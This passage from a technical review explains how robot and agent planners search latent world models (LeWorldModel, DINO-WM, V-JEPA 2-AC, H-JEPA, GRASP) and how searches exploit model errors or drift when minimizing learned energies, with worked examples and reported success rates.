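After H actions, the planning cost is the squared distance between the last predicted state and the encoded goal image:

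C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_{H+1} − enc(o_goal)‖²

The planner searches for actions that make this cost low.

Training requires only recordings of actions and the images that followed, without rewards or task descriptions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) minimizes the prediction error ‖f(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖². The planning cost does not appear in this loss. It is a by-product of learning to predict, unlike the energies in IRED and energy-based transformers. The loss does not require states closer to the goal in latent space to be fewer steps away from it.

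Training on prediction error alone also permits the collapse that LeCun and colleagues demonstrated, in this case an encoder that gives every image the same vector. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the frozen encoder of DINOv2, an existing image model. LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch and adds a second loss that pushes the latent states toward a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction, which a constant vector cannot match.

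### Searching for a low-cost plan

In a simple example, states are one-dimensional and each action adds to the state, so z′ = z + a. The start is 0, the goal is 3, and a plan consists of two actions. The cost is then (a₁ + a₂ − 3)², and the plan (0, 0) has a cost of 9.

Gradient-based planning backpropagates the cost through the rollout and updates the actions by gradient descent. Here the derivative for each action is 2 · (0 − 3) = −6. With a step size of 0.1, both actions become 0.6, the predicted end state moves to 1.2, and the cost falls from 9 to 3.24. A second step lowers the cost to 1.17.

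The cross-entropy method needs no gradient. It draws random plans from a bell curve, computes the cost of each, and keeps the few with the lowest cost, known as the elites. The mean and spread of the elites define the bell curve for the next round. For example, the first round might draw five plans around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1.

| Plan | Predicted end | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.44 |
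| (0.4, 1.0) | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| (−0.5, 0.9) | 0.4 | 6.76 |
| (0.3, −0.7) | −0.4 | 11.56 |
| (−1.1, −0.2) | −1.3 | 18.49 |

With the first two plans as elites, the new mean is (0.8, 0.8), which has a cost of 1.96. The standard deviations shrink to 0.4 and 0.2. A plan that reaches the goal is now about three standard deviations from the mean, so another round of five samples would probably miss it. Practical planners draw far more samples. In Push-T, a simulated task, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. For this task, Maes and colleagues draw 300 plans per round, keep 30, and run up to 30 rounds, so producing one plan takes up to 9,000 rollouts.

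Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, also samples plans but averages all of them, with weights that fall as the cost rises. In its simplest form, the weight of plan i is

w_i = exp(−C_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(−C_j/λ)

This is the Boltzmann distribution over the sampled plans, with λ as the temperature. At λ = 1, the first plan in the table gets a weight of 0.75, the second gets 0.25, and the others get almost nothing. The weighted average is about (1.0, 0.7), with a cost of 1.70. A higher temperature would give the worse plans more weight.

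### Replanning after a few actions

Small prediction errors add up over a rollout. Suppose an action in the real world moves the state only 80% as far as the model predicts. The plan (1.5, 1.5) then ends at 2.4 instead of 3. If the agent executes only the first action, it observes that it is at 1.2 and can replan from there. An action of 1.8 then takes it to 2.64, and another of 0.36 takes it to 2.93. Executing part of a plan and then replanning from a new observation is called model predictive control.

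Zhou and colleagues compared replanning with carrying out a whole plan from the cross-entropy method without correction. Replanning raised the agent's success rate from 80% to 98% in a simple maze, from 86% to 90% on Push-T, and from 74% to 96% on a task that requires passing through a door in a wall.

### From DINO-WM to LeWorldModel

DINO-WM showed that one world model can be used to plan for many goals without further training. The user supplies a new goal image, and the search looks for actions that reach it. Its closest competitor was DreamerV3, a world model that learns to reconstruct images. Without rewards, DreamerV3 matched DINO-WM on the two navigation tasks but solved only 30% of Push-T trials, while DINO-WM solved 90%.

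DINO-WM plans slowly, however, taking 53 seconds for 10 rounds of 100 plans each, largely because it represents each state with 196 vectors, one per image patch. LeWorldModel represents the whole image with one vector of 192 numbers and plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It reached 96% on Push-T, compared with 92% for DINO-WM in the same test.

Zhou and colleagues had also tried a single vector, DINOv2's summary of the whole image, and success on Push-T fell to 44%. The two results suggest that one vector can be enough if the encoder learns along with the world model. A general-purpose summary may omit the block's exact position, but training an encoder to predict the effects of pushing favors representations that keep it.

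LeWorldModel did worse than both DINO-WM and an earlier model called PLDM on the simplest task, in which a dot moves between two rooms. Yet a small network could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's latent states almost perfectly. Maes and colleagues conclude that the problem lies outside the latent states, for example in the predictions or the planning procedure. Another possibility is that the distances between latent states are a poor guide to the route, which could make the planning cost hard to minimize even if the states contain all the information the planner needs.

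### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robots

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied the same approach to real robot arms. Its encoder, with about a billion parameters, learned from internet video and then stayed frozen. V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model with about 300 million parameters, learned the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video. The paper calls the planning cost an energy and defines it as the sum of absolute differences between the predicted and goal states, instead of the squared distance.

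The researchers tested the model in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. Each success rate in the table is an average over 10 trials in each laboratory. Octo is a model trained to imitate demonstrations, and it outputs actions directly.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 75% | 15% |
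| Move a held box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The cross-entropy method took 16 seconds per action, with 800 samples in each of 10 rounds. Planning with Cosmos, a video generation model, took 4 minutes per action with only 80 samples per round, and never completed a pick-and-place task. Cosmos might have done better with 800 samples per round, but each action would then have taken about 40 minutes.

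For picking and placing, the user supplied three goal images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The program switched from one image to the next after a fixed number of steps. The planner looked only one action ahead, so it relied on people for the long-range planning. This may be why the robot did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

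The energy landscape was smooth, but its minimum was slightly off. In one test, the correct action was a movement of −0.1 along one axis, and the energy was lowest near −0.05. A robot that replans after every action can still reach the target, because each new plan covers part of the remaining distance. In the reaching trials, the arm got closer with each step and stopped within 4 cm of the target. The method was more sensitive to camera position, because the world model has to infer from the image which direction each action moves the arm. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked throughout.

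### H-JEPA: subgoals from a higher level

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, replaced hand-picked subgoals with predicted ones. They stacked further world models on top of LeWorldModel, each with its own latent space and a longer time step. In their simulated tasks, one prediction at level 1 covers 5 steps of the environment, one at level 2 covers 10, and one at level 3 covers 20. Planning starts at the top:

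1. The top level searches for macro-actions, learned summaries of several actions, that bring its last predicted state close to the goal.
2. The first state in that plan becomes the subgoal for the level below.
3. The lower level searches for actions whose predicted result, encoded into the higher level's latent space, is close to the subgoal.
4. Level 1 produces real actions. The agent executes 10 environment steps' worth and replans from the top.

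At each level, the planner starts from many random candidates, improves them by gradient descent and keeps the one with the lowest cost, which is a form of lowest-energy selection.

The largest gain came in Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze to a place shown in an image. Success rose from 18% with LeWorldModel alone to 39% with two levels and 73% with three. It was 63% with four, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the fourth level lowered success. *CriticJEPA* (2026) later measured a 67.6% success rate for three-level H-JEPA models over 450 episodes, so the result holds up fairly well.

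Two mechanisms contribute to the gain, and the first is a smoother planning cost. The robot's legs swing back and forth much faster than its body moves through the maze, so their position is hard to predict far ahead, and the higher levels mostly discard it. In the level-1 latent space, nearly all distant places are about equally far from the goal, which gives a gradient planner little guidance. At the higher levels, the cost rises gradually along the corridors. IRED gets a similar benefit from searching a smooth energy landscape before a sharp one.

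The other mechanism is dividing a long route into short stretches. To separate the effects of the two, Zhang and colleagues kept the flat level-1 planner of a three-level model but measured its distance to the goal in a higher latent space. This scored at most 22%, compared with 18% for the original flat planner. They also compared H-JEPA with HWM, a hierarchy that uses subgoals but a single latent space. Three-level H-JEPA solved nearly twice as many mazes as HWM, which implies that subgoals alone roughly doubled the flat planner's score. The smoother cost therefore helps a flat planner only a little, but greatly improves one that already uses subgoals.

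On Push-T, models with three or more levels performed poorly, probably because they had too little training data. Each training clip has to be long enough for the top level, and many Push-T recordings are too short, so the three-level model saw only 58% as many examples per pass through the data as the flat one. On real robot video, Zhang and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded human ones but did not run the plans on a robot.

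The main results of the four systems are below. The Push-T and AntMaze tests differ in difficulty, so the rates are not a ranking.

| System | Task | Planner | Success | Planning time or computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Push-T | cross-entropy | 90% | 53 seconds per plan |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | cross-entropy | 96% | under 1 second per plan |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | real robot, place a cup | cross-entropy | 80% | 16 seconds per action |
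| LeWorldModel | Visual AntMaze | gradient | 18% | budget of 10¹⁴ operations per episode |
| H-JEPA, three levels | Visual AntMaze | gradient | 73% | same budget |

### When gradients beat sampling

Sampling has often outperformed gradient-based planning in practice, even though a gradient gives a direction for every action at once and so should require far fewer rollouts. The next table compares planners that minimize the same cost on the same world model. DINO-WM ran without replanning in this comparison.

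| World model and task | Cross-entropy | Basic gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, simple maze | 80% | 22% | – |
| DINO-WM, Push-T | 86% | 28% | – |
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 96% | 26% | 84% |
| PLDM, Push-T | 78% | 5% | 80% |

Adam is a gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable separately and carries momentum from one step to the next. Switching from basic gradient descent to Adam raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 26% to 84%, so most of the earlier failures came from badly scaled steps. With PLDM, Adam and the cross-entropy method performed about equally well.

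Long rollouts make the scaling problem worse. The first action's effect on the final state is multiplied by a derivative at each later prediction. In a plan with 50 actions, if each later prediction enlarges a small change by 20%, the first action's effect grows about 7,600-fold. If each shrinks it by 20%, the effect almost vanishes. The last action's effect passes through none of them, so no single step size suits both actions.

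Obstacles cause a different problem. Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) show in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* that successful routes often lead away from the goal at first, so gradient descent on the distance to the goal can get stuck. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) also found in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that gradient-based planning tends to produce plans that succeed only in the model. After they retrained the world model to counter this, gradient planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

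Sampling works poorly when the search space is large. Suppose a plan works only if every number in it falls in the better half of its range. About one random plan in a thousand works if the plan has 10 numbers, but only about one in 10³⁰ if it has 100. The cross-entropy method bases later rounds of sampling on the best plans from earlier rounds, but this helps only if the first round found plans worth imitating.

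Psenka and colleagues designed a gradient planner, GRASP, for long plans. It treats the intermediate states as unknowns to be adjusted along with the actions, and penalizes any mismatch between them and the model's predictions. In the two-action example, with s as the state after the first action, the penalty is

(a₁ − s)² + (s + a₂ − 3)²

Each action now appears in only one term, so its gradient passes through a single prediction, and the program can compute all the predictions in parallel. GRASP adds Langevin noise to the intermediate states, which helps them move around obstacles, and pushes every predicted state toward the goal. It also occasionally takes ordinary gradient steps through the full rollout. On long plans, it improved success by up to 10% over existing planners in less than half the computing time.

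Gradient-based planning therefore works best when the model's derivatives are well behaved and the plan contains many numbers, while sampling is safer for short plans and rough cost landscapes. It may also be best to search less. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to propose plausible actions and uses the world model only to score them. Compared with earlier latent planners, success rose from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks involving contact with objects and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks. Planning was also 32 times faster than with the cross-entropy method.

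*WARP-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar change to H-JEPA, replacing 30 to 90 gradient iterations per level with a single round of proposals from which it picks the best. *CriticJEPA* summarizes the idea in its subtitle, "World Models Are Better Critics Than Optimizers". This kind of planner needs the cost only to rank plans that resemble recorded behavior, not to have useful gradients everywhere. However, it can't find a plan that the proposal model never generates.

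### Where the planning cost comes from

In all four systems, people choose the goal image and the distance formula, while training determines the world model and usually the encoder. The distance reflects only what the encoder keeps in the latent state. When Zhang and colleagues trained on robot videos filmed in many different rooms, the encoder kept the room, which is easy to predict, and dropped the robot arm. Plans then scored no better than not moving. They solved the problem by adding a loss that required the model to infer each action from the states before and after it.

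A goal image can also specify details the user probably doesn't care about, such as the position of a robot's legs when it reaches its destination. The V-JEPA 2-AC paper suggests that goals in ordinary language would often be more natural.

A learned value function can replace the distance. It estimates how much reward an agent will collect from a state s on the way to a goal g, and training makes successive estimates consistent:

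V(s_t, g) ≈ r_t + γV(s_{t+1}, g)

Here r is the reward for one step and γ is a discount of at most 1 on later rewards. If every step before the goal has a reward of −1 and γ is 1, the value is minus the number of steps left. A state just behind a wall might be 1 unit from the goal but 10 steps away by the door, so its value would be −10. A planner that minimizes −V(ẑ_{H+1}, g) would therefore prefer a state near the door to that one. Maes and colleagues trained value functions like this only to teach comparison systems that choose actions without planning.

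TD-MPC2, an earlier system, plans with a learned value function. It adds up predicted rewards over a short horizon and uses the value function to estimate rewards beyond it. People choose the reward, and training determines the encoder, world model, reward predictor and value function. The system therefore depends on rewards in its training data. When Zhou and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 without rewards, it failed every trial on all four tasks for which they report success rates.

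LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, combines a hand-set cost with a learned one. The cost of a state is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost IC is built in and never changes. For a robot, it might be high when the battery is nearly empty or a motor overheats. The trainable critic TC learns to predict the intrinsic cost of later states by minimizing the squared difference between TC(s) and the intrinsic cost the agent recorded some time after s. It could learn, for instance, that being far from a charger leads to an empty battery. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights of the cost terms to suit the current task. The planner then minimizes the total cost over a predicted sequence of states.

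LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be fixed so that learning cannot shift the agent's basic drives, though other researchers dispute that this would make the agent safe. H-JEPA, which LeCun coauthored, takes its name and its hierarchy of world models from the same proposal, but it plans toward goal images and has neither an intrinsic cost nor a critic.

| Source of the cost | Chosen by people | Learned |
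|---|---|---|
| Goal image | image, distance formula | encoder, world model |
| Value function | reward, discount | encoder, world model, value function |
| LeCun's proposal | intrinsic cost | encoder, world model, critic |

Even a fixed intrinsic cost depends on learned predictions when a planner uses it. The rule that an empty battery is bad may never change, but the planner applies it to the battery level that the world model predicts. If the model overestimates how much charge will be left after a long walk, the planner will assign the walk too low a cost.

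## How planners exploit errors in a world model

A planner keeps the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it favors plans whose cost the world model underestimates. Suppose many plans all have a true cost of 1, and the model's estimates scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of 100 estimates will typically be about 0.75, and the lowest of 10,000 about 0.61. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

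Agrawal and colleagues measure the problem with the model-simulator gap, the true distance to the goal after running a plan in the simulator minus the distance the world model predicted. Rearranging the definition gives

predicted distance = true distance − gap

Any search step that lowers the predicted distance must therefore lower the true distance, widen the gap, or do both. Once the true distance is hard to reduce further, most of the apparent progress comes from widening the gap.

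### A system that caps its actions

With a start at 0, a goal at 3 and two actions, the previous section's model, z′ = z + a, predicts that the plan (1.5, 1.5) will end at 3 with a cost of 0. If the real system caps each action at 1, the plan will actually end at 2 with a cost of 1. The table shows gradient descent from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, using squared distances.

| Step | Each action | Predicted cost | True cost | Gap |
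|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.00 | 9.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.18 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The first two steps make real progress. From the fourth step on, the predicted cost falls only because the gap widens. If the training data contained only actions below 1, the model would fit them perfectly, and its validation error would not reveal the problem.

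The error does no harm here because no two-action plan can get closer to the goal than 2. It can do harm with three actions, because the model gives (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) the same predicted cost of 0, although their true costs are 4 and 0.

### What happened on PointMaze

Agrawal and colleagues measured the gap on PointMaze, where a planner pushes a ball through a simple maze, using 50 trajectories held out from the world model's training. The gap grew under gradient-based planning and stayed near zero under the cross-entropy method, probably because gradients point directly towards changes that exploit the model's errors, while the cross-entropy method's random sampling finds such changes only by chance.

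They offer two explanations for why gradient-based planning performs poorly. One is that the search tries actions unlike those in the training data, which lead to unfamiliar states where the model's errors build up over the rollout. The other is that the planning cost is a rough function of the actions, with flat regions and poor local minima.

A search stuck in a poor local minimum ends with a high predicted cost, so its user can see that it failed, whereas a search that has exploited an error ends with a low predicted cost and a high true cost. The growing gap on PointMaze is therefore evidence of poor local minima, but exploited errors could still cause other failures.

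### Sampling can exploit errors too

The cross-entropy method's near-zero gap does not hold on every task. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the method's current plan in the simulator after every round of sampling. Of the problems that at least one of these plans solved with DINO-WM, the final plan failed on none of the 50 in PointMaze but on 64 of the 122 in Wall, where an agent must pass through a door.

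On the Wall task, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This failure rate was highest for MPPI on Wall.

The cause on Wall was an error in the released training data. One unit of action moves the agent two units in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates and predicted only half the true change in position, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The model's validation error looked normal. After the researchers corrected the positions and fine-tuned the model, the final plan's success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

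Clipping every action to the range in the training data would fix the capped-action example. On Wall, it only reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16%, because the failing plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

The researchers also could not reliably recognize the failing plans from the model's predictions. On Wall, the predicted cost was about as good as chance at separating plans that still worked from plans that no longer did. The predicted end states looked realistic because the search had selected them for resembling the goal.

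Replanning hides much of this problem. In the capped example, an agent that has reached 2 can observe its position and take one more action of 1 to reach the goal. On Wall, the cross-entropy method reached 88% success with a second plan and searches of only 10 rounds, which end before the plans get worse. A planner can therefore have a high success rate with replanning even if a single search often exploits the model's errors.

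### Retraining on planned trajectories

The most direct repair is to train the model on the actual outcomes of plans that exploit its errors. In online world modeling, Agrawal and colleagues take the start and end of a recorded trajectory, plan between them by gradient descent, and run the planned actions in the simulator. They add the resulting states to the training data, train the model on them, and repeat. In the capped example, an action of 1.5 would move the state in the simulator by only 1, and the model could learn the cap from that result.

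The next table gives success rates with replanning, for gradient-based planning with Adam and for the cross-entropy method (CEM).

| World model | PushT, Adam | PointMaze, Adam | Wall, Adam | PushT, CEM | PointMaze, CEM | Wall, CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DINO-WM | 76% | 68% | 80% | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| Online retraining | 76% | 88% | 80% | 92% | 96% | 90% |
| Adversarial training | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% | 98% | 94% |

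Online retraining raised Adam's success on PointMaze by 20 points but did not help on PushT or Wall. Without replanning, retraining did not clearly help on any task. Success went from 54% to 52% on PushT, from 24% to 14% on PointMaze and from 10% to 18% on Wall. Basic gradient descent with replanning gained more on Wall, from 12% to 38%, but remained far behind Adam.

Retraining did not improve performance on PushT even though it fixed the prediction errors it targeted, so accurate predictions evidently aren't enough for a gradient planner. The original model's one-step predictions were worse on planned trajectories than on recorded ones, and after retraining they no longer were.

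One possible reason is that correcting a model can make its planning cost harder to descend, as the capped example shows. Suppose the model has learned the cap, the goal is 0.5, and a one-action search starts at a = 2. The model correctly predicts an end state of 1. A slightly smaller action would still take the state to 1, so the gradient is zero and the search stays at 2. The original model, which ignored the cap, would have led the search straight to the right action, 0.5.

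Online retraining also needs a simulator or a real robot to test plans that may go wrong. The simulator took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds to run 25 steps, depending on the task, while the world model took 0.03 seconds.

### Adversarial training of the world model

Adversarial world modeling needs no simulator. It changes each recorded state and action slightly, in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway:

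min over θ of the average of max ‖f(z_t + δ_z, a_t + δ_a) − z_{t+1}‖²

The maximum is over changes δ_z and δ_a whose entries are no larger than ε_z and ε_a. Finding the exact maximum would be slow, so the method starts from a random change, takes one gradient step that raises the error, and clips the result to the allowed range. A more thorough search for the worst change gave similar planning results but took more computation.

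The training target is slightly inaccurate, since a slightly different action usually leads to a slightly different state. Training on it introduces a small error but keeps the model's predictions from jumping when its inputs change a little. A planner then has fewer sharp errors to exploit and a smoother cost to descend. In a plot of one PushT problem, the region of low cost around the best plan became visibly broader.

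With Adam and replanning, this method beat online retraining on all three tasks. Gradient planning with this method can also match the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Without replanning, the success rate with Adam rose to 82% on PushT, 70% on PointMaze and 34% on Wall.

These results favor the rough-landscape explanation but don't prove it, because adversarial training also removed the extra prediction error on planned trajectories. The comparison with online retraining is also uneven, since adversarial training used 20,000 trajectories on PushT and 2,000 on PointMaze, while online retraining used 6,000 and 500.

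The benefit of adversarial training shrinks on harder problems. With goals 50 steps away instead of 25, it raised success on PushT only from 16% to 26%. In a task where a robot arm gathers small particles, adversarial training improved gradient descent but made the cross-entropy method worse.

### Limiting gradients through the state

GRASP, the parallel planner introduced in the previous section, leaves the world model unchanged and restricts how the search can use it. Because GRASP adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions, it can also exploit the model's errors through those states. Psenka and colleagues took states far from the goal and changed them slightly along the gradient. The model then predicted that doing nothing for one step would reach the goal.

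GRASP therefore blocks the gradient that runs through the state input. With s̄ as a copy of the state that the gradient treats as a constant, the loss is

Σ ‖f(s̄_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖² + γ Σ ‖f(s̄_t, a_t) − g‖²

The first term moves each state towards the prediction from the state before it, but no longer towards values that exploit errors in the next prediction. This change also stops information about the goal from passing backward through the plan, so the second term pulls every prediction directly towards the goal g. On its own, the second term favors greedy routes, which is one reason GRASP also needs noise.

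In tests on PushT with 40-step plans, blocking the state gradient raised success from 46.6% to 59.0%. GRASP blocks it only part of the time, because Psenka and colleagues prove that no differentiable loss can ignore the state gradient and still have exactly the feasible plans as its minima. After every 100 of its own steps, GRASP takes 25 ordinary gradient steps through the full rollout. Without these steps, success fell to 1.6%.

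The table shows success rates and median times on longer PushT plans. The times count successful trials only.

| Plan length | Cross-entropy | Gradient descent | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61.4%, 35.3 s | 51.0%, 18.0 s | 59.0%, 8.5 s |
| 50 | 30.2%, 96.2 s | 37.6%, 76.3 s | 43.4%, 15.2 s |
| 60 | 7.2%, 83.1 s | 16.4%, 146.5 s | 26.2%, 49.1 s |
| 70 | 7.8%, 156.1 s | 12.0%, 103.1 s | 16.0%, 79.9 s |
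| 80 | 2.8%, 132.2 s | 6.4%, 161.3 s | 10.4%, 58.9 s |

On 30-step plans, GRASP succeeded about as often as the cross-entropy method and took less time on PushT (75.2% in 9.1 seconds, against 76.0% in 23.6) and PointMaze (99.8% in 2.1 seconds, against 100% in 6.3). On Wall, it succeeded slightly less often (95.0% against 100%), and both methods took 2.1 seconds.

*GRASP*, an ICML 2026 poster by Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, adds results on other world models. On Reacher, where a two-jointed arm has to match a goal position, one variant of GRASP scored 70%, compared with 42% for gradient descent and 38% for the cross-entropy method. Its lead on Cube was 4 to 8 points.

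It is less clear how far GRASP closes the model-simulator gap. The paper says its metrics measure "task success under the learned world model". If the model judged success, a plan that exploited an error would count as solved. The poster argues that action gradients can be trusted because actions have few dimensions and the training data cover them thoroughly. But on Wall, the planner exploited the model's response to large actions, and GRASP would exceed the cap in the capped example for the same reason.

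### Comparing a plan with its own prediction

Tian and colleagues propose a fix that changes neither the world model nor the search method. They train a small network on real transitions to infer the action taken between two successive latent states. During planning, they apply it to the predicted states and add a penalty when the inferred action differs from the planned one. Each prediction of their world models covers five actions, and the network can't recover their order from the two states, so it infers only their sum.

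With the cross-entropy method and no replanning, the penalty raised success from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, while adding at most 3.1% to planning time. With replanning, success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube but hardly changed on Wall. The penalty can also reject good plans. On PointMaze, where the search had not been turning solved problems into failures, success fell from 100% to 92%.

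### When the goal distance is wrong

These repairs all address the model's predictions or the search, but a planner can also fail because a small distance to the goal image does not mean the agent is close to succeeding. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao et al., 2026) studied this problem in LeWorldModel on TwoRoom, the navigation task where it had done unexpectedly badly. Success fell from 91% for goals 25 steps away to 27% for goals 75 steps away.

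In every failed episode, the agent got stuck in a region far from the goal. The researchers placed the agent at each point of a grid, encoded the image, and measured its latent distance to the goal. For one start and goal, the rank correlation between latent distance and the length of the real route was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. Some distant regions had misleadingly small latent distances. These come from the distance formula, so they remain even when every prediction is correct. If both distances in the model-simulator gap are latent distances, the gap can be zero while the agent is stuck in the wrong room.

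The latent states contain the agent's position, so the researchers changed only how the planner measures distance. They connected each latent state from a sample of the training data to its near neighbors and used the length of the shortest path through this network as the planning cost. Success at 75 steps rose to 94.6%. The new cost also worked better than the old one when the simulator replaced the world model's predictions, which confirms that better predictions alone would not have solved the problem.

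Other researchers train a cost instead. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) starts with goals close enough for the raw latent distance to work. It then uses successful runs to train the cost to rank later observations as closer to the goal than earlier ones, and gradually moves the starting points farther away. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) uses recorded trajectories to learn to estimate the time between two states. Planning with that estimate helped where the layout of the environment determines progress, but on tasks with a lot of physical contact, planning worked better with the ordinary distance in a latent space trained with the same time information. A trained cost also has errors, which a planner can exploit just as it exploits errors in the world model.

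## Minimizing an energy beyond the states it was trained on

A planner can keep lowering its predicted cost after real progress has stopped, because its world model mispredicts where the actions lead. A learned energy can mislead a search similarly even without a world model. Small enough steps keep lowering the energy, but they aren't guaranteed to keep improving the answer.

Minimization can go beyond the states the energy was trained on in four ways. The search can drift past the correct answer if it runs for more steps than in training. It can also settle in a spurious minimum. Choosing the candidate with the lowest energy can select one whose energy is far too low for its quality. Finally, the input may be so unlike the training data that the energy landscape around it is unreliable from the start.

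### How a search drifts past the answer

Drift can occur even if the energy has only one minimum. Take the energy

E(y) = (k/2)(y − m)²

where m is the position of the minimum and k is the curvature. The gradient is k(y − m), so each minimization step multiplies the distance to m by 1 − αk. With αk = 0.5, every step halves the distance, and a search that starts at 0 reaches

y_K = m(1 − 0.5^K)

after K steps. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and unrolled training measures the error only after two steps. The candidate is then at 0.75m, so the error is zero when m = 4/3. The minimum is then a third too far out, the same fault as in the one-weight example.

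The table shows the search continuing past two steps, with k = 1 and α = 0.5. It also shows a harder input, whose energy has the same minimum but half the curvature, so each step covers only a quarter of the remaining distance.

| Step | y, familiar input | E, familiar input | y, harder input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.889 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.056 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 0.014 | 0.771 |
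| 4 | 1.250 | 0.003 | 0.911 |
| 5 | 1.292 | 0.001 | 1.017 |
| 6 | 1.313 | 0.000 | 1.096 |

On the familiar input, every step after the second makes the answer worse while the energy falls towards zero. On the harder input, extra steps improve the answer until the fifth and then make it worse. Extra steps can therefore help on hard problems, as they do in IREM, even if the energy's minimum is not at the correct answer.

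Training with longer searches reduces the drift. In this example, the minimum lies at 1.14 after training with three steps, 1.03 with five and 1.001 with ten. Energy-based transformers, which could not train stably with more than two or three steps, are more prone to drift than models trained with longer searches.

Randomizing the number of steps also helps. With a single start and a fixed number of steps, the loss places one condition on two adjustable numbers, m and k, so many pairs satisfy it, including m = 1 with αk = 1, where each step lands exactly on the minimum and there is no drift. Mixing different numbers of steps favors this pair. Even with the curvature fixed, the best m falls from 1.33 to 1.22 when half the searches take two steps and half take three, and to 1.12 when half take two and half take ten.

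Random starts move the minimum less directly. A search from s ends at s/4 + 3m/4 after two steps. With m = 4/3, starts of −1 and 1 therefore end at 0.75 and 1.25. Changing m can't bring these end points together, and the best m is still 4/3. To remove the error, training has to increase the curvature until the end point no longer depends on the start, at which point m must be 1. A replay buffer moves the minimum more directly because it supplies starts near the answer. If half the searches start at 0 and half at 1, the best m is 1.17 even with fixed curvature.

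In *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning*, Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues (2023) proved that, for linear updates and squared-error losses, if a model has enough parameters to reach the lowest possible training loss with N steps, no other number of steps can improve on it. They also tested deep equilibrium networks, which iterate an update towards a fixed point, on text prediction, image classification and image segmentation. Extra steps brought the networks closer to the fixed point but did not improve the results. Performance mostly leveled off instead of falling, which suggests that even when the fixed point differs from the trained answer, it may be close to it.

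Extra steps did help in meta-learning, where a network adapts to each new task by gradient descent and usually can't fit all its training tasks at once. Even there, the best results came before gradient descent converged. These experiments used test data similar to the training data, so they don't conflict with gains on harder problems.

### Looped models past their training depth

Researchers have also measured what happens when looped models repeat their update for too long. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, derived the effect for a simplified attention block that learns which nodes of a graph are connected. After t loops, the block's state is

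H_t = U + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) · (P^(3^t) − U)

The matrix P describes the graph's edges, and each loop triples the distance information has spread. The matrix U has the same value for every pair of nodes, and γ is a learned number.

If γ were 1, more loops would never make the result worse. But when training uses too few loops to finish the computation, the result contains errors, and shrinking it towards U lowers the squared error. Training therefore produces a γ slightly below 1, and further loops compound the shrinkage until all pairs of nodes look connected. If three loops keep 90% of the difference from U, six loops keep only 5%, because the exponent grows from 13 to 364.

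Extra loops therefore help only within a limited range. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on paths of four nodes. With six loops, it recovered every connection in paths of 16 nodes, but it failed with fewer or more. Training with more loops widened the range.

The decline can be abrupt. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained looped transformers to simulate small machines that change state after every input symbol. After 32 symbols and 32 loops, the models' final answers were all correct. Accuracy fell to 60.8% after one more loop and to 22.3% after 64 loops.

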